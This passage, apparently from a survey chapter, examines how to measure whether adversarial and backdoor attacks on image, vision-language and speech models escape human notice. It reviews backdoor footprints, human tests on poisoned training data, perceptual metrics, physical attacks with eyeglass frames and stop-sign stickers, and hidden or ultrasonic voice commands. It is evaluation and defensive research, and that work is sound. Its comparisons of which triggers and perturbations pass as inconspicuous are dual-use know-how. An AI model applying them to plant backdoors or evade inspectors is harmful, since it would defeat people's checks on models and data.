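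The threshold doesn't work well either. "Of the order of" describes how ζ behaves as n grows, which nobody can check on one test set of fixed size. If evaluators read it as a plain limit, it is extremely strict. For the moderators' 1,200 pictures, log(n)/n is about 0.006, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate would have to agree to within 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error on Anna's 5-point advantage is about 7 points. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because the limit shrinks faster than the margin of error, which is proportional to 1/√n.

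Reports are more useful when they give the advantage for the whole set with its margin of error and judge single pictures separately. If 20 out of 40 moderators flag a striped picture but they flag only 10% of clean pictures, the striped picture isn't stealthy, even if the attack's average is excellent.

### Backdoors measured in three places

Tajalli and colleagues studied how much the choice of what to inspect matters for backdoors. They ran ten attacks on four image data sets and three types of network, and measured the traces, or "footprints", that each attack left in three places:

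- In input space, they compared each picture with and without the trigger, using ten measures of pixel changes and visual similarity.
- In feature space, they looked at the numbers that the network computes just before its final output, and measured how clearly pictures with the trigger separate from clean ones.
- In parameter space, they looked for individual channels, the network's internal filters, that react unusually strongly to the trigger or have an unusually large influence on later layers.

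The main comparison covers 76 combinations of attack, data set and share of poisoned data, all on the same type of network. The table lists the attacks with the smallest average footprint in each place. The figures are percentiles among the tested attacks, so a lower number means a smaller footprint.

| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 15 | 67 | 70 |
| Adap-Patch | 57 | 23 | 52 |
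| Grond | 42 | 33 | 19 |

BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour shades in a picture. The change is very hard to see, but the attack leaves large traces inside the network. No attack left the smallest traces in all three places.

Tajalli and colleagues also calculated how closely pairs of measures agree when they rank the attacks, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average agreement was 0.69 between two measures in input space, 0.61 in feature space and 0.50 in parameter space. When the two measures came from different spaces, the average was −0.09 for input and feature space, −0.28 for input and parameter space, and 0.42 for feature and parameter space.

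There is good evidence that measures agree more within a place than between places. The gap was 0.50 in the pooled data, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.62 even after the researchers accounted for results from the same attack being related. The evidence is weaker that hiding a trigger from viewers makes it more conspicuous in the parameters. The pooled correlation for that pair was −0.24, with an interval of −0.41 to 0.07, so there may be no such trade-off.

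An attack can also leave a small footprint because it failed. Adap-Patch had its smallest feature footprint on a data set where it succeeded only 41.6% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking without the 15 combinations with success rates below 60%, and the same three attacks ranked best. A cut-off of 80% left Adap-Patch and Grond with only one combination each, so the researchers retrained those two until each had 15 runs. Every run had a smaller footprint than all 28 comparison models on two of the three measures for the place where that attack did best.

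Most inspectors couldn't measure these footprints, which are not detection rates. Only one of the 16 measures works with the network's weights alone. The rest need clean data and either the trigger or a list of the poisoned training pictures. A researcher running a benchmark has these, but a company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't. A large footprint means that evidence of the backdoor exists, but not that such a company could find it.

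### One poisoned picture in five

Xiang and colleagues tested whether people could spot pictures poisoned by their own clean-label attack. The attack targets developers who use an image generator to enlarge a small training set, and it adds the trigger while the generator is producing a picture. For each of three data sets, the researchers put together 200 groups of five pictures, four clean and one poisoned. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and asked them to find the poisoned picture in each group.

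Someone guessing at random would pick the wrong picture 80% of the time. The participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on small pictures from CIFAR-10, 80.43% on a selection from ImageNet and 79.45% on photographs of cars, an average of 80.22%. They therefore chose the poisoned picture 19.78% of the time and each clean one about 20.06% of the time, an advantage of −0.3 points.

Xiang and colleagues call the result statistically indistinguishable from guessing but report no test or confidence interval. A rough calculation supports them. If every participant judged all 200 groups, there were 4,000 choices per data set, and chance alone would move the failure rate by about 1.2 points in either direction. If the participants divided the groups among themselves, there were only 200 choices, and the margin is about 5.5 points. All three results are well within both margins. But with only 200 choices,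 the study might have missed a real ability to find the poisoned picture 25% of the time instead of 20%.

The average could also hide one skilled participant. If 19 participants guessed and a twentieth was right half the time, the average failure rate would be 78.5%, close to the result for cars. A company that can choose its auditors would want to know about that person, so the results for each participant matter as much as the average.

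In some ways the participants had an easier task than a real auditor, because they were warned, had four clean pictures for comparison and knew that exactly one picture in each group was poisoned. Their failure is therefore more convincing evidence about people who check training data. But the groups reproduced the 20% share of poisoned pictures in the training set's target class, and it would take a separate test to show whether a guard or moderator would notice the trigger at inference. The attack's success rate was 98% on CIFAR-10, 72% on the ImageNet selection and 40% on the cars.

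## Measuring whether people notice a changed image

Tests with human viewers take time and money, so most researchers only calculate how much an attack changes a picture and infer that people wouldn't notice. In 2022, Liu and colleagues knew of very few attack papers that had tested human viewers. A calculated measure can be a reasonable guide for faint noise, especially if the inspector has the original, but it can be badly wrong for other changes or for inspectors who have never seen the original.

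### Equal norms that look different

A norm depends only on how much individual values change, not on whether a person could see the combined effect. Suppose a picture of 200 by 200 pixels shows vertical black and white stripes, each ten pixels wide, and someone moves it one pixel to the right. At each of the 19 boundaries between stripes, one column of pixels flips between black and white. This changes 11,400 colour values by their full range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ norm is 1, the maximum, and the L2 norm is about 107, roughly ten times that of a perturbation that moves every value by 8 steps out of 255. Yet a person would see the same stripes as before. Photographs have softer edges, so shifting them produces smaller norms, but the norms can still be large for a change that hardly anyone would notice.

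Real attacks show the same mismatch. WaNet, a backdoor attack, uses a slight warping of the whole picture as its trigger. Liu and colleagues measured an average L2 norm, divided by image size, of 0.105 for WaNet and 0.101 for PGD (projected gradient descent), a common attack that adds noise within a limit of 8/255. When students saw the original image next to the changed one, they noticed the warping in 28.5% of cases, but they noticed the noise added by inference-time attacks in 62.0% of cases on average.

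Two kinds of noise with similar norms can also look quite different. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Two of the older attacks, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, had the same L∞ budget of 16/255, and AnyAttack had a slightly smaller L2 norm (0.057 against 0.060). Ten participants picked the half of a set of pictures that looked most perturbed to them. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack pictures and 54% of the SSA-CWA ones.

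### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Researchers who want something closer to human vision than a norm usually report one of three measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between the n colour values x of the original and the values x′ of the altered picture:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means that the pictures are more alike. If every value moves by 8 steps, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Turning 39 black pixels white in a picture of 200 by 200 pixels also gives 30.1 dB, although the two changes look nothing alike. This is because the MSE is the squared L2 norm divided by n, so for pictures of a given size, PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale and has the same weaknesses. The shifted stripes get 10.2 dB, which suggests a badly damaged picture.

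The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in both pictures and averages the results. For one pair of windows x and y, the formula is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) × (2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness in a window and σ² is the variance, which is high when the window has strong contrasts. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when light and dark spots are in the same places in both windows. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero, and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Identical windows score 1.

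The table applies the formula to three changes that all have a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The windows have medium brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the sky and 0.2 in the foliage.

| Change | Window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every value goes up by 8 steps | Sky or foliage | 0.998 |
| Values go up or down by 8 steps at random | Clear sky | 0.53 |
| Values go up or down by 8 steps at random | Foliage | 0.99 |

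Brightening the whole window leaves its pattern intact, so SSIM hardly changes. Random noise lowers the score more in the sky, where detail is faint, than in the foliage, where contrasts are strong. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people noticed noise more easily on plain backgrounds such as a blue sky or a white wall. But SSIM still penalizes the shifted stripes, because it compares windows at fixed positions. In a window of 8 by 8 pixels with an edge down the middle, a shift of one pixel lowers the score to about 0.76.

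LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs the original and changed images through a neural network trained on images and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. It weights these responses using people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. A score of 0 means the responses are identical, and higher scores mean the images differ more. The score depends on the network, so evaluators should name the version they used. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, an attacker could in principle optimise a perturbation to get a low score without making it harder for people to see.

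All three measures are usable for noise, and SSIM and LPIPS have the advantage of accounting for the picture's content. However, an average over the whole picture is misleading for patches, because most of the picture is unchanged. In the study by Liu and colleagues, BadNets, a backdoor attack that stamps a 4-by-4-pixel black-and-white square in one corner, had an average SSIM of 0.953, about the same as PGD noise at 0.957. But people who could see the original alongside the changed image noticed patches in 92.7% of cases on average. For a patch, the evaluator should at least report its size and contrast and the lowest SSIM of any window.

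All three measures are also a poor guide to changes to the whole picture, such as colour filters. They calculate a distance from the original, but an inspector who has never seen the original can only judge whether the picture looks normal.

### 1,526 questionnaires

Liu and colleagues tested how well such measures predict what people notice. They applied 20 published attacks, 10 inference-time and 10 backdoor, to six image collections, including traffic signs, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. They generated 1,000 adversarial pictures for each attack and collection and calculated 24 measures: four norms, MSE, PSNR, SSIM and 17 others, including LPIPS.

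They then sent questionnaires to senior and graduate students of computer science at three institutions. In six weeks they received 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire contained 20 pictures or pairs and followed one of three designs:

- With the original alongside (504 responses), participants saw pairs of pictures and answered whether the two looked identical. In 10% of the pairs they were.
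- With similar clean images (512 responses), participants first saw three clean pictures from the same collection. They then judged whether 20 other pictures looked benign or suspicious.
- With no reference (510 responses), participants answered the same question without the three examples.

| Reference | Adversarial pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Inspector's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
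| Original alongside | 75.9% | 5.23% | 71 points |
| Similar clean images | 62.2% | 12.46% | 50 points |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.70% | 44 points |

Participants who saw three clean examples had a higher inspector's advantage (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate) than participants with no reference. Those without a reference had a higher detection rate, which Liu and colleagues had not expected, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean pictures. Going by the detection rates alone, Liu and colleagues concluded that their results refute a claim in other papers that adversarial pictures more easily escape people who don't know the data.

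The 5.5-point difference between these two advantages is probably not due to chance. If about a tenth of the pictures in both designs were clean, the margin of error is roughly 3.6 points, although it would be wider if it accounted for each participant giving 20 answers. The measure d′ from signal detection theory, which corrects differently for how readily people say a picture was changed, gives the same order, with values of 2.3, 1.5 and 1.2.

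The reversal may not hold for every kind of picture. MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on patches of photographs, looks odd even when unaltered. Participants flagged 30.3% of its clean pictures after seeing examples and 48.8% without them. For ImageNet, the false alarm rate stayed under 5.5% in all three designs, so the lack of a reference can't have added more than 5.5 points of false alarms. So on ordinary photographs, even a modest rise in detection could make people without a reference better at telling altered pictures from clean ones.

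The result with the original alongside is also not fully comparable with the other two, because participants were asked a different question. A participant can see that two pictures differ without finding either suspicious.

The type of change made a large difference. Participants noticed 62.0% of the noise-based inference-time attacks when they saw the original alongside, and 49.4% when they saw only similar clean images. Most of these attacks used a budget of 8/255, which Liu and colleagues consider too large to go unnoticed. The same budget is the basis for calling attacks like Trainwreck stealthy. But five of the six image collections consist of very small pictures, which the researchers enlarged fourfold, making each noisy pixel bigger. Noise was harder to notice in ImageNet photographs, which have higher resolution and busier content. The averages therefore probably overstate how visible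 noise at this budget is in an ordinary photograph.

Participants noticed backdoor triggers made of noise more often, in 70% to 80% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a trigger has to be strong enough for the model to learn it. Attackers may have become better at hiding triggers since then, as the participants Xiang and colleagues tested in 2026 couldn't pick out the poisoned pictures at all.

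The calculated measures followed much the same pattern in all six collections, but people's ability to notice an attack depended heavily on the picture's size and content. A small patch, for example, was harder to notice in a large photograph. An evaluator who tests an attack on one collection can't assume that people will notice it equally often in another.

### Colour filters and the limits of the measures

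One of the 20 attacks uses an Instagram colour filter as its trigger. The table compares it with WaNet and with an attack that puts a square patch on the picture. The last three columns give the share of adversarial pictures that participants flagged.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Original alongside | Similar clean images | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (warping) | 33.6 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
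| Square patch | 19.0 | 0.874 | 0.072 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram filter | 12.6 | 0.722 | 0.083 | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |

The filter scores worst of these attacks on all three measures. Participants who had the original almost always noticed the filter, but most of those without it accepted the filtered picture as normal. Participants almost always flagged the patch, with or without the original. An evaluator who relied on PSNR would advise an attacker to use the patch instead of the filter, which would be a serious mistake if the inspector doesn't have the original.

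The filter was not perfectly hidden even then. Based on the average false alarm rates, the inspector's advantage was 21 to 27 points with similar clean images for reference and 9 to 15 points with no reference. Even these figures may overstate the advantage on a social media platform, where moderators see many harmless photographs with filters. Liu and colleagues calculated their false alarm rates from ordinary pictures in the six collections. If moderators flagged harmless filtered photographs as often as the attack images, their advantage against this attack would be zero.

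WaNet shows why raw detection rates can mislead. Participants flagged more of its pictures when they had no reference than when they saw the original alongside, but they also flagged far more clean pictures. The advantage was 23 points with the original, 5 with similar clean images and 9 with no reference.

Liu and colleagues also calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the attacks matched the ranking by detection rate. The table gives the strength of each correlation, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

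| Measure | All attacks: original alongside | All attacks: similar clean images | All attacks: no reference | Noise only: similar clean images | Noise only: no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

When participants had the original image, the plain L2 norm correlated with their responses as well as the more elaborate measures did. Without the original, the correlations were much weaker, and none of the 24 measures reached 0.7 across all attacks. LPIPS did somewhat better than the others, but these correlations come from only 23 versions of the attacks, so small differences between measures mean little. Liu and colleagues still found strong correlations without the original for attacks that add noise, but only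 weak ones for the other categories.

The L∞ norm, which most evaluations use to set the budget, had almost no correlation (0.05) with detection among noise attacks when participants had similar clean images, partly because many of these attacks used the same budget and the norm hardly varied. For the same reason, the norm helps little in judging which of several attacks at 8/255 is the least visible. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm, had a slightly larger L∞ norm than PGD, but participants who had the original image noticed it in only 23.3% of cases.

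### Newer tests with viewers

The main attack in the study by Zhao and colleagues is M-Attack-V2, which makes a vision-language model describe a picture as if it showed something else. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures in random order, knew to look for perturbations, and had no originals for comparison. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested perturbations that people could add to photographs of themselves to stop face-swapping programs from copying their faces. Its 72 participants rated visible flaws from 1 to 5. In the table, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a flag.

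| Study | Attack | Adversarial pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Inspector's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack-V2, budget 16/255 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 40 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack-V2, budget 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 21 points |
| Lyu and colleagues | AIR | 34.5% | 7.4% | 27 points |
| Lyu and colleagues | CMUA | 61.1% | 7.4% | 54 points |
| Lyu and colleagues | Disrupt Attack | 74.1% | 7.4% | 67 points |

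Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the pictures with a budget of 16/255 passed the human check, but the participants hardly ever flagged a clean picture, so a flag was strong evidence of an attack. Halving the budget roughly halved the participants' advantage. They flagged fewer perturbed pictures and more clean ones, probably because they had less evidence.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the results over ten groups of viewers but didn't report the size of the groups. The groups probably had several members each, because results for the larger budget varied between groups by only 1.7 points, whereas the scores of single viewers judging 25 perturbed pictures would move in steps of 4 points. The 1.7-point variation doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of pictures. If detection rates for individual pictures typically differ from the average by 30 points, a different set of 25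 could easily move the result by 12 points in either direction.

Participants labeled 84% of AnyAttack's pictures and 54% of SSA-CWA's as perturbed in a separate test that can only rank attacks. Each of the ten participants saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and was told that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were. Since everyone had to choose 20 pictures, the average across the four attacks had to be 50%, however visible the perturbations were. Participants chose about 30% of the pictures from M-Attack-V2 and about 30% from its predecessor, which shows that these two attacks were less conspicuous than the other two but not that 70% of their pictures would go unnoticed.

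AIR, the attack Lyu and colleagues propose, changes the lighting of the face and adds a little noise. Participants rated it much better than the two older attacks, but the comparison was uneven because AIR had a noise budget of 0.02 (about 5 steps out of 255) and the others had 0.05 (about 13 steps). The smaller budget alone could explain much of the difference. Participants rating flaws may also not count a change of lighting as one, even if they would have noticed it beside the original. Lyu and colleagues consider such a change acceptable, which is reasonable for a portrait that nobody will compare with another, but the photograph's owner may disagree.

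Lyu and colleagues also calculated two measures that don't need the original image. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, gave CMUA a much worse score than Disrupt Attack (156.3 against 61.0), although participants complained more about Disrupt Attack. CLIP-IQA uses a neural network to estimate image quality, and its scores put all three attacks in the same order as the participants did. Measures of this type suit an inspector who doesn't have the original better, but agreement on three attacks isn't much evidence for them.

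A test can also produce a high score without measuring whether people notice the attack. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* by Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) describes an attack that adds a second object to the background, such as a castle behind a teapot, so that a classifier reports "castle". Three annotators looked at each of 5,400 attacked pictures and chose its main subject from four options. The majority chose the intended subject in 5,398 cases. The attack therefore preserved the main subject, which is what someone posting a pirated or prohibited picture needs. But nobody asked the annotators whether a picture looked fake, and they saw no clean pictures for comparison, so a clumsily added castle would have passed as long as the teapot remained the main subject.

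### How to run a valid test

Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with approval rates above 95%, paid $0.50 per questionnaire and collected 200 questionnaires for the design that showed the original image beside the changed one. As checks, each questionnaire included two pairs of identical pictures and two pairs of completely different ones. Workers called about half of the pairs of each kind different, so their answers were practically random. The researchers blamed fraudulent workers or automated programs, and abandoned the trial because of its cost and the poor data.

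Without those checks, the paper might have reported that the attacks were moderately stealthy and that the type of attack made no difference. Random answers would have given a detection rate of about 50% for every attack, well below the students' 75.9%. The inspector's advantage would have revealed the problem because it would have been close to zero even for the completely different pairs.

A sound test of an attack's visibility involves the following steps.

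1. Match the test to the real inspector. If the inspector will have the original, show it. If not, leave it out, and ask whether the picture looks suspicious instead of whether it has changed. The way people make the comparison matters too. A one-pixel shift is hard to see in two pictures side by side, but it can be obvious as a small jump when they alternate in the same place on the screen.
2. Choose clean controls from the pictures that the inspector normally sees, including filtered and badly compressed ones. Save and resize them in the same way as the adversarial pictures, or participants may learn to recognise the file format instead of the attack. It also helps to show each photograph altered to half of the participants and clean to the other half, so that the choice of subject doesn't favour either set.
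3. Include attention checks of both kinds, with clean pictures and with changes that nobody could miss. A participant who always answers "identical" will pass every check that uses identical pairs. Four checks are too few, because someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of passing them all, and about 12 out of 200 such people would get through. With eight checks, it would be fewer than one. The evaluator should decide before the test whom to exclude, because leaving in careless participants makes an attack look stealthier.
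4. Show the picture at the size at which the inspector will see it, and report whether participants could zoom in. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels and hides some of the noise, while enlarging it makes the noise easier to see. If the resized version is also what the model receives, the evaluator has to check that the attack still works on it.
5. Set the viewing time to match the job. The students' pace of a few seconds per picture may suit a test of moderators with a long queue, but not one of investigators who suspect fraud.
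6. Use enough pictures as well as enough people. If 100 people all judge the same ten pictures, the result may be precise for those ten and still be wrong for the attack in general.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the advantage that the evaluator wants to rule out. Suppose participants make 50 judgements of altered pictures and 50 of clean ones, and flag 22% of the first and 20% of the second. The measured advantage is only 2 points, but the margin of error is about 16, so the true advantage could be as high as 18. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes roughly 510 judgements of each kind if all are independent. Since one person's answers tend to resemble each other, it would be safer to double that number. About 50 participants could provide that many by judging 20 altered and 20 clean pictures each.

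An even split between altered and clean pictures gives the smallest margin of error for a given number of judgements. If nine out of ten pictures were adversarial, as in the paired test by Liu and colleagues, 1,020 independent judgements would give a margin of about 8 points instead of 5, because so few of them would concern clean pictures. However, real inspectors see adversarial pictures far less often than an even split implies, and may become less watchful. An evaluator with the budget for a second test could show participants a long series containing only a few adversarial pictures and check whether the advantage persists.

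## Physical objects and sound that bystanders may notice

Someone who puts stickers on a road sign or plays a recording in a room can't control the model's input as exactly as someone editing the pixels of an image file, because the change reaches the model through a camera or microphone. The change has to be strong enough to survive that step, and people nearby may then see or hear it too. Bystanders rarely know what the object looked like before, so the change needs to be non-suspicious rather than imperceptible.

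### Why a physical change has to be larger

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) measured how much printing distorts a perturbation. Digitally changing photographs of faces by an average of 1.7 steps out of 255 per pixel made a face recognition network name the wrong person. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, more than 13 times as large as the digital change.

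Distance causes another problem. A sign 40 feet away appears an eighth as wide as it does at 5 feet and covers a sixty-fourth of the area. A detail that fills 8 by 8 pixels at the shorter distance shrinks to a single pixel at the longer one. Angle and light also vary, so the attacker looks for one perturbation that works under many conditions:

minimise the average of L(t(x + δ), y\*) over many viewing conditions t

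Here x is the clean picture, δ the perturbation, y\* the wrong label the attacker wants, and t a condition such as "from 30 feet, at an angle, in the shade". A pattern that works from only one position does badly on average, so the search tends to produce coarse shapes with strong contrast. Sharif and colleagues also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly, and colours their printer couldn't reproduce.

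Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that the camera has to register the change, which sets a lower limit on its size. A perturbation budget, ε, sets only an upper limit. If the smallest change the camera can reliably register is already visible to people, no attack through that camera can be invisible, whatever ε the evaluator chooses.

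### Patterned spectacle frames

Sharif and colleagues confined their perturbation to the front of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and attached it to real frames. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera and moving their heads slightly.

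All three researchers could avoid being recognised as themselves, with success rates of 80% to 100%. Impersonating a randomly chosen person was less reliable. Four of the six attempts worked in about 88% to 100% of images. The other two worked in only 16%, and in none once the system required a minimum level of confidence. One researcher also needed larger, more conspicuous frames for some of the attacks.

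Sharif and colleagues call the attacks stealthy in their paper's title, but they didn't test this with observers. They write that only studies with people can measure inconspicuousness adequately, and they leave such studies for later work. The same group reported one in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), along with a new method that trains a network to produce patterns resembling those of real eyeglass frames. They showed each of 301 people pictures of 15 real and 15 adversarial frames and asked which ones an algorithm had generated. In the table, the answer "generated" counts as a flag.

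| Adversarial frames | Adversarial frames flagged | Real frames flagged | Inspector's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 method, for printing | 66% | 39% | 27 points |
| 2018 method, for printing | 55% | 39% | 16 points |
| 2018 method, digital only | 51% | 39% | 12 points |
| 2018 method, digital, also evades a detection program | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| 2018 method, digital, made to work for many wearers | 62% | 39% | 23 points |

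The newer frames were less conspicuous and worked better. When people wore them, the average success rate rose from 67% to 97% for avoiding recognition and from 31% to 70% for impersonation. Patterns that also had to evade a detection program or work for many wearers were easier to spot. The difference between printed and digital patterns was not statistically significant.

The group also tried to make the 2016 patterns less conspicuous with an L∞ limit. A limit of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 31 steps out of 255) cut the success rate of digital impersonation to 13% or less. A limit of 0.47 mostly restored the success rate but didn't make the frames any less noticeable. Participants took them for real 30% of the time, compared with 31% without a limit.

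An attacker needs only one good pair of glasses and can choose which design to use. Participants judged the least conspicuous 14% of the printable designs to be real at least 60% of the time, which is about the average for real frames. But some of those designs may have scored well by chance, so an evaluator who selects the best ones should test them again with new participants.

The study is better evidence of how people judge the patterns than of how they react to someone wearing them. Participants saw flat pictures of frames that all had the same shape, and they judged real frames to be artificial 39% of the time. A guard sees the frames on a face for a few seconds and wouldn't ask whether an algorithm had designed them. Colourful frames might pass as a fashion choice, or they might make the guard remember the visitor. A suitable test would have volunteers wear adversarial frames, equally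 colourful ordinary frames or plain frames as they walk past guards. The colourful ordinary frames are the most important control because they would show whether guards react to the adversarial pattern or just to bright glasses.

### Altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They either covered the whole sign with a printed poster with a faint pattern, or put stickers on a real sign. Some stickers imitated graffiti with the words "love" and "hate", and others were plain black and white blocks. The researchers photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed some of them from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour.

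| Change | Training data of the network | Success in photographs | Success from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with faint pattern | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures count an attack as successful only if the network read the sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen. The researchers had cut the sign out of each picture by hand before giving it to the network. When they cropped less carefully, the success rate of the black and white stickers dropped to 70% on the first network and 60% on the second.

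A self-driving car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, using a program called an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a reply from 2017, reported that the attack failed against such detectors. Eykholt and colleagues answer that they had set out to attack classifiers, and that they later extended their method to a detector called YOLO. Stickers redesigned for a detector may look quite different from the original ones, so an evaluator can't combine the new stickers' success with the old stickers' appearance.

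Eykholt and colleagues report no test of how bystanders react. They assume that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it, and they show a photograph of a real sign with graffiti for comparison. This assumption is plausible for drivers, who only need to recognise a stop sign, but a road worker may clean or replace the sign without suspecting an attack. A test should therefore ask people whether they would report the sign as well as whether they think someone has tampered with it. The control signs should include some with ordinary graffiti. If people report these as often as the attacked signs, they can't tell the attack from vandalism, but the attack may still be removed soon.

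The poster's pattern is faint, but the attacker has to cover an entire sign with it, and someone close up might notice the edges or the paper. A photograph of the finished sign wouldn't show whether anyone would have noticed the attacker putting the poster up.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead of altering the sign. The paper calls the sticker inconspicuous to someone looking at the camera's picture. People at the junction have nothing to notice, but anyone who cleans or inspects the camera might find the sticker, so the evaluator would need to test whether mechanics notice it, rather than pedestrians.

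### Speech that people hear as noise

Researchers use "hidden" for three quite different kinds of sound, which need different listening tests.

| Kind of sound | What a person nearby hears | What to ask in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated speech | Noise | Could this be speech, and would you check your device? |
| Ultrasound | Ideally nothing | Can you hear anything at all? |
| Change masked by louder sound | Music or ordinary speech | Does this differ from the original, or sound odd by itself? |

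In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) obfuscated recorded speech by removing features that people use to understand it but a speech recognition program doesn't need. They played the results to two smartphones and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write down what they heard. The workers could replay the clips and earned an extra $0.20 for each correct answer. No worker heard both the original and the obfuscated version of the same command.

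| Command | Phones: normal | Phones: obfuscated | People: normal | People: obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

On average, people understood 41% of the obfuscated clips and 81% of the normal ones. The 41% figure is misleading because it would be 24% without "Call 911", which people understood better after obfuscation. Carlini and colleagues had thought this clip was unintelligible. An attacker's or evaluator's impression is no substitute for a test, and separate results for each command are more informative than an average.

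The researchers then attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source program whose internals they knew. Sphinx recognised one command in 82 of 100 attempts, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. When people transcribed the attack audio, only one of 377 transcriptions had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for normal speech.

That result is strong evidence that people couldn't understand the commands, but not that they wouldn't notice them. In the smartphone tests, the sound next to the phones was about 88 decibels, far louder than ordinary conversation, while the background noise in the room was about 53. The phones also stopped recognising speech from more than 3.5 metres away. Anyone in the room would have heard a loud burst of noise. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) also objects that device owners can hear obfuscated commands and become suspicious.

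Carlini and colleagues tested whether people took an obfuscated Sphinx command for speech by placing it between two normal phrases and asking workers to transcribe the recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the middle part, and the researchers concluded that most people believed it wasn't speech. But some workers may have recognised a voice and left it out because they couldn't make out the words. The test also didn't include ordinary noise in the same position, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

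In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used more sensitive tests. They made new clips with the Sphinx method and recruited 100 people for each of five experiments. In the first, participants heard a clip forwards and backwards and had to choose which version contained English. The two versions had the same length, loudness and frequencies, so participants couldn't simply pick the harsher noise. They could tell the two apart even though people can't easily transcribe such clips. In later experiments, participants completed familiar phrases and solved simple sums that they had heard only in obfuscated form.

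An attack may fail a stealth requirement if a bystander merely recognises that a command has been played. A phone's owner who hears only "nine-one-one" in the noise can guess what the phone is about to do. But these participants knew that about half of the clips contained hidden English, and an unsuspecting person would probably do worse. A realistic test would play the clip while participants are busy with something else, mix in ordinary household noises as controls, and ask afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual.

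### Commands above the range of hearing

People can't hear ultrasonic sound, which has frequencies above roughly 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second). *DolphinAttack* (2017) describes how to send voice commands on an ultrasonic signal. This works because microphones don't respond in perfect proportion to the sound they receive. The resulting distortion creates new frequencies, including the difference between two that arrive together. Tones of 25,000 and 26,000 hertz can produce a 1,000-hertz signal inside the microphone, although nobody in the room hears a tone of that pitch. The same distortion can turn an ultrasonic signal back into speech.

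*Inaudible Voice Commands* reports that ultrasonic commands had success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo smart speaker at 2 metres. People can't hear ultrasound however carefully they listen, so a large listening test would add little. But loudspeakers can distort sound and may give off a faint audible version of the command, so it makes sense to test a few young listeners with good hearing, close to the loudspeaker and at the volume the attack needs.

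A command that people in the room can't hear may be much easier to notice later. The microphone converts it into audible frequencies, so if the device stores its recordings, a reviewer can play the file and hear the command.

### Changes masked by louder sound

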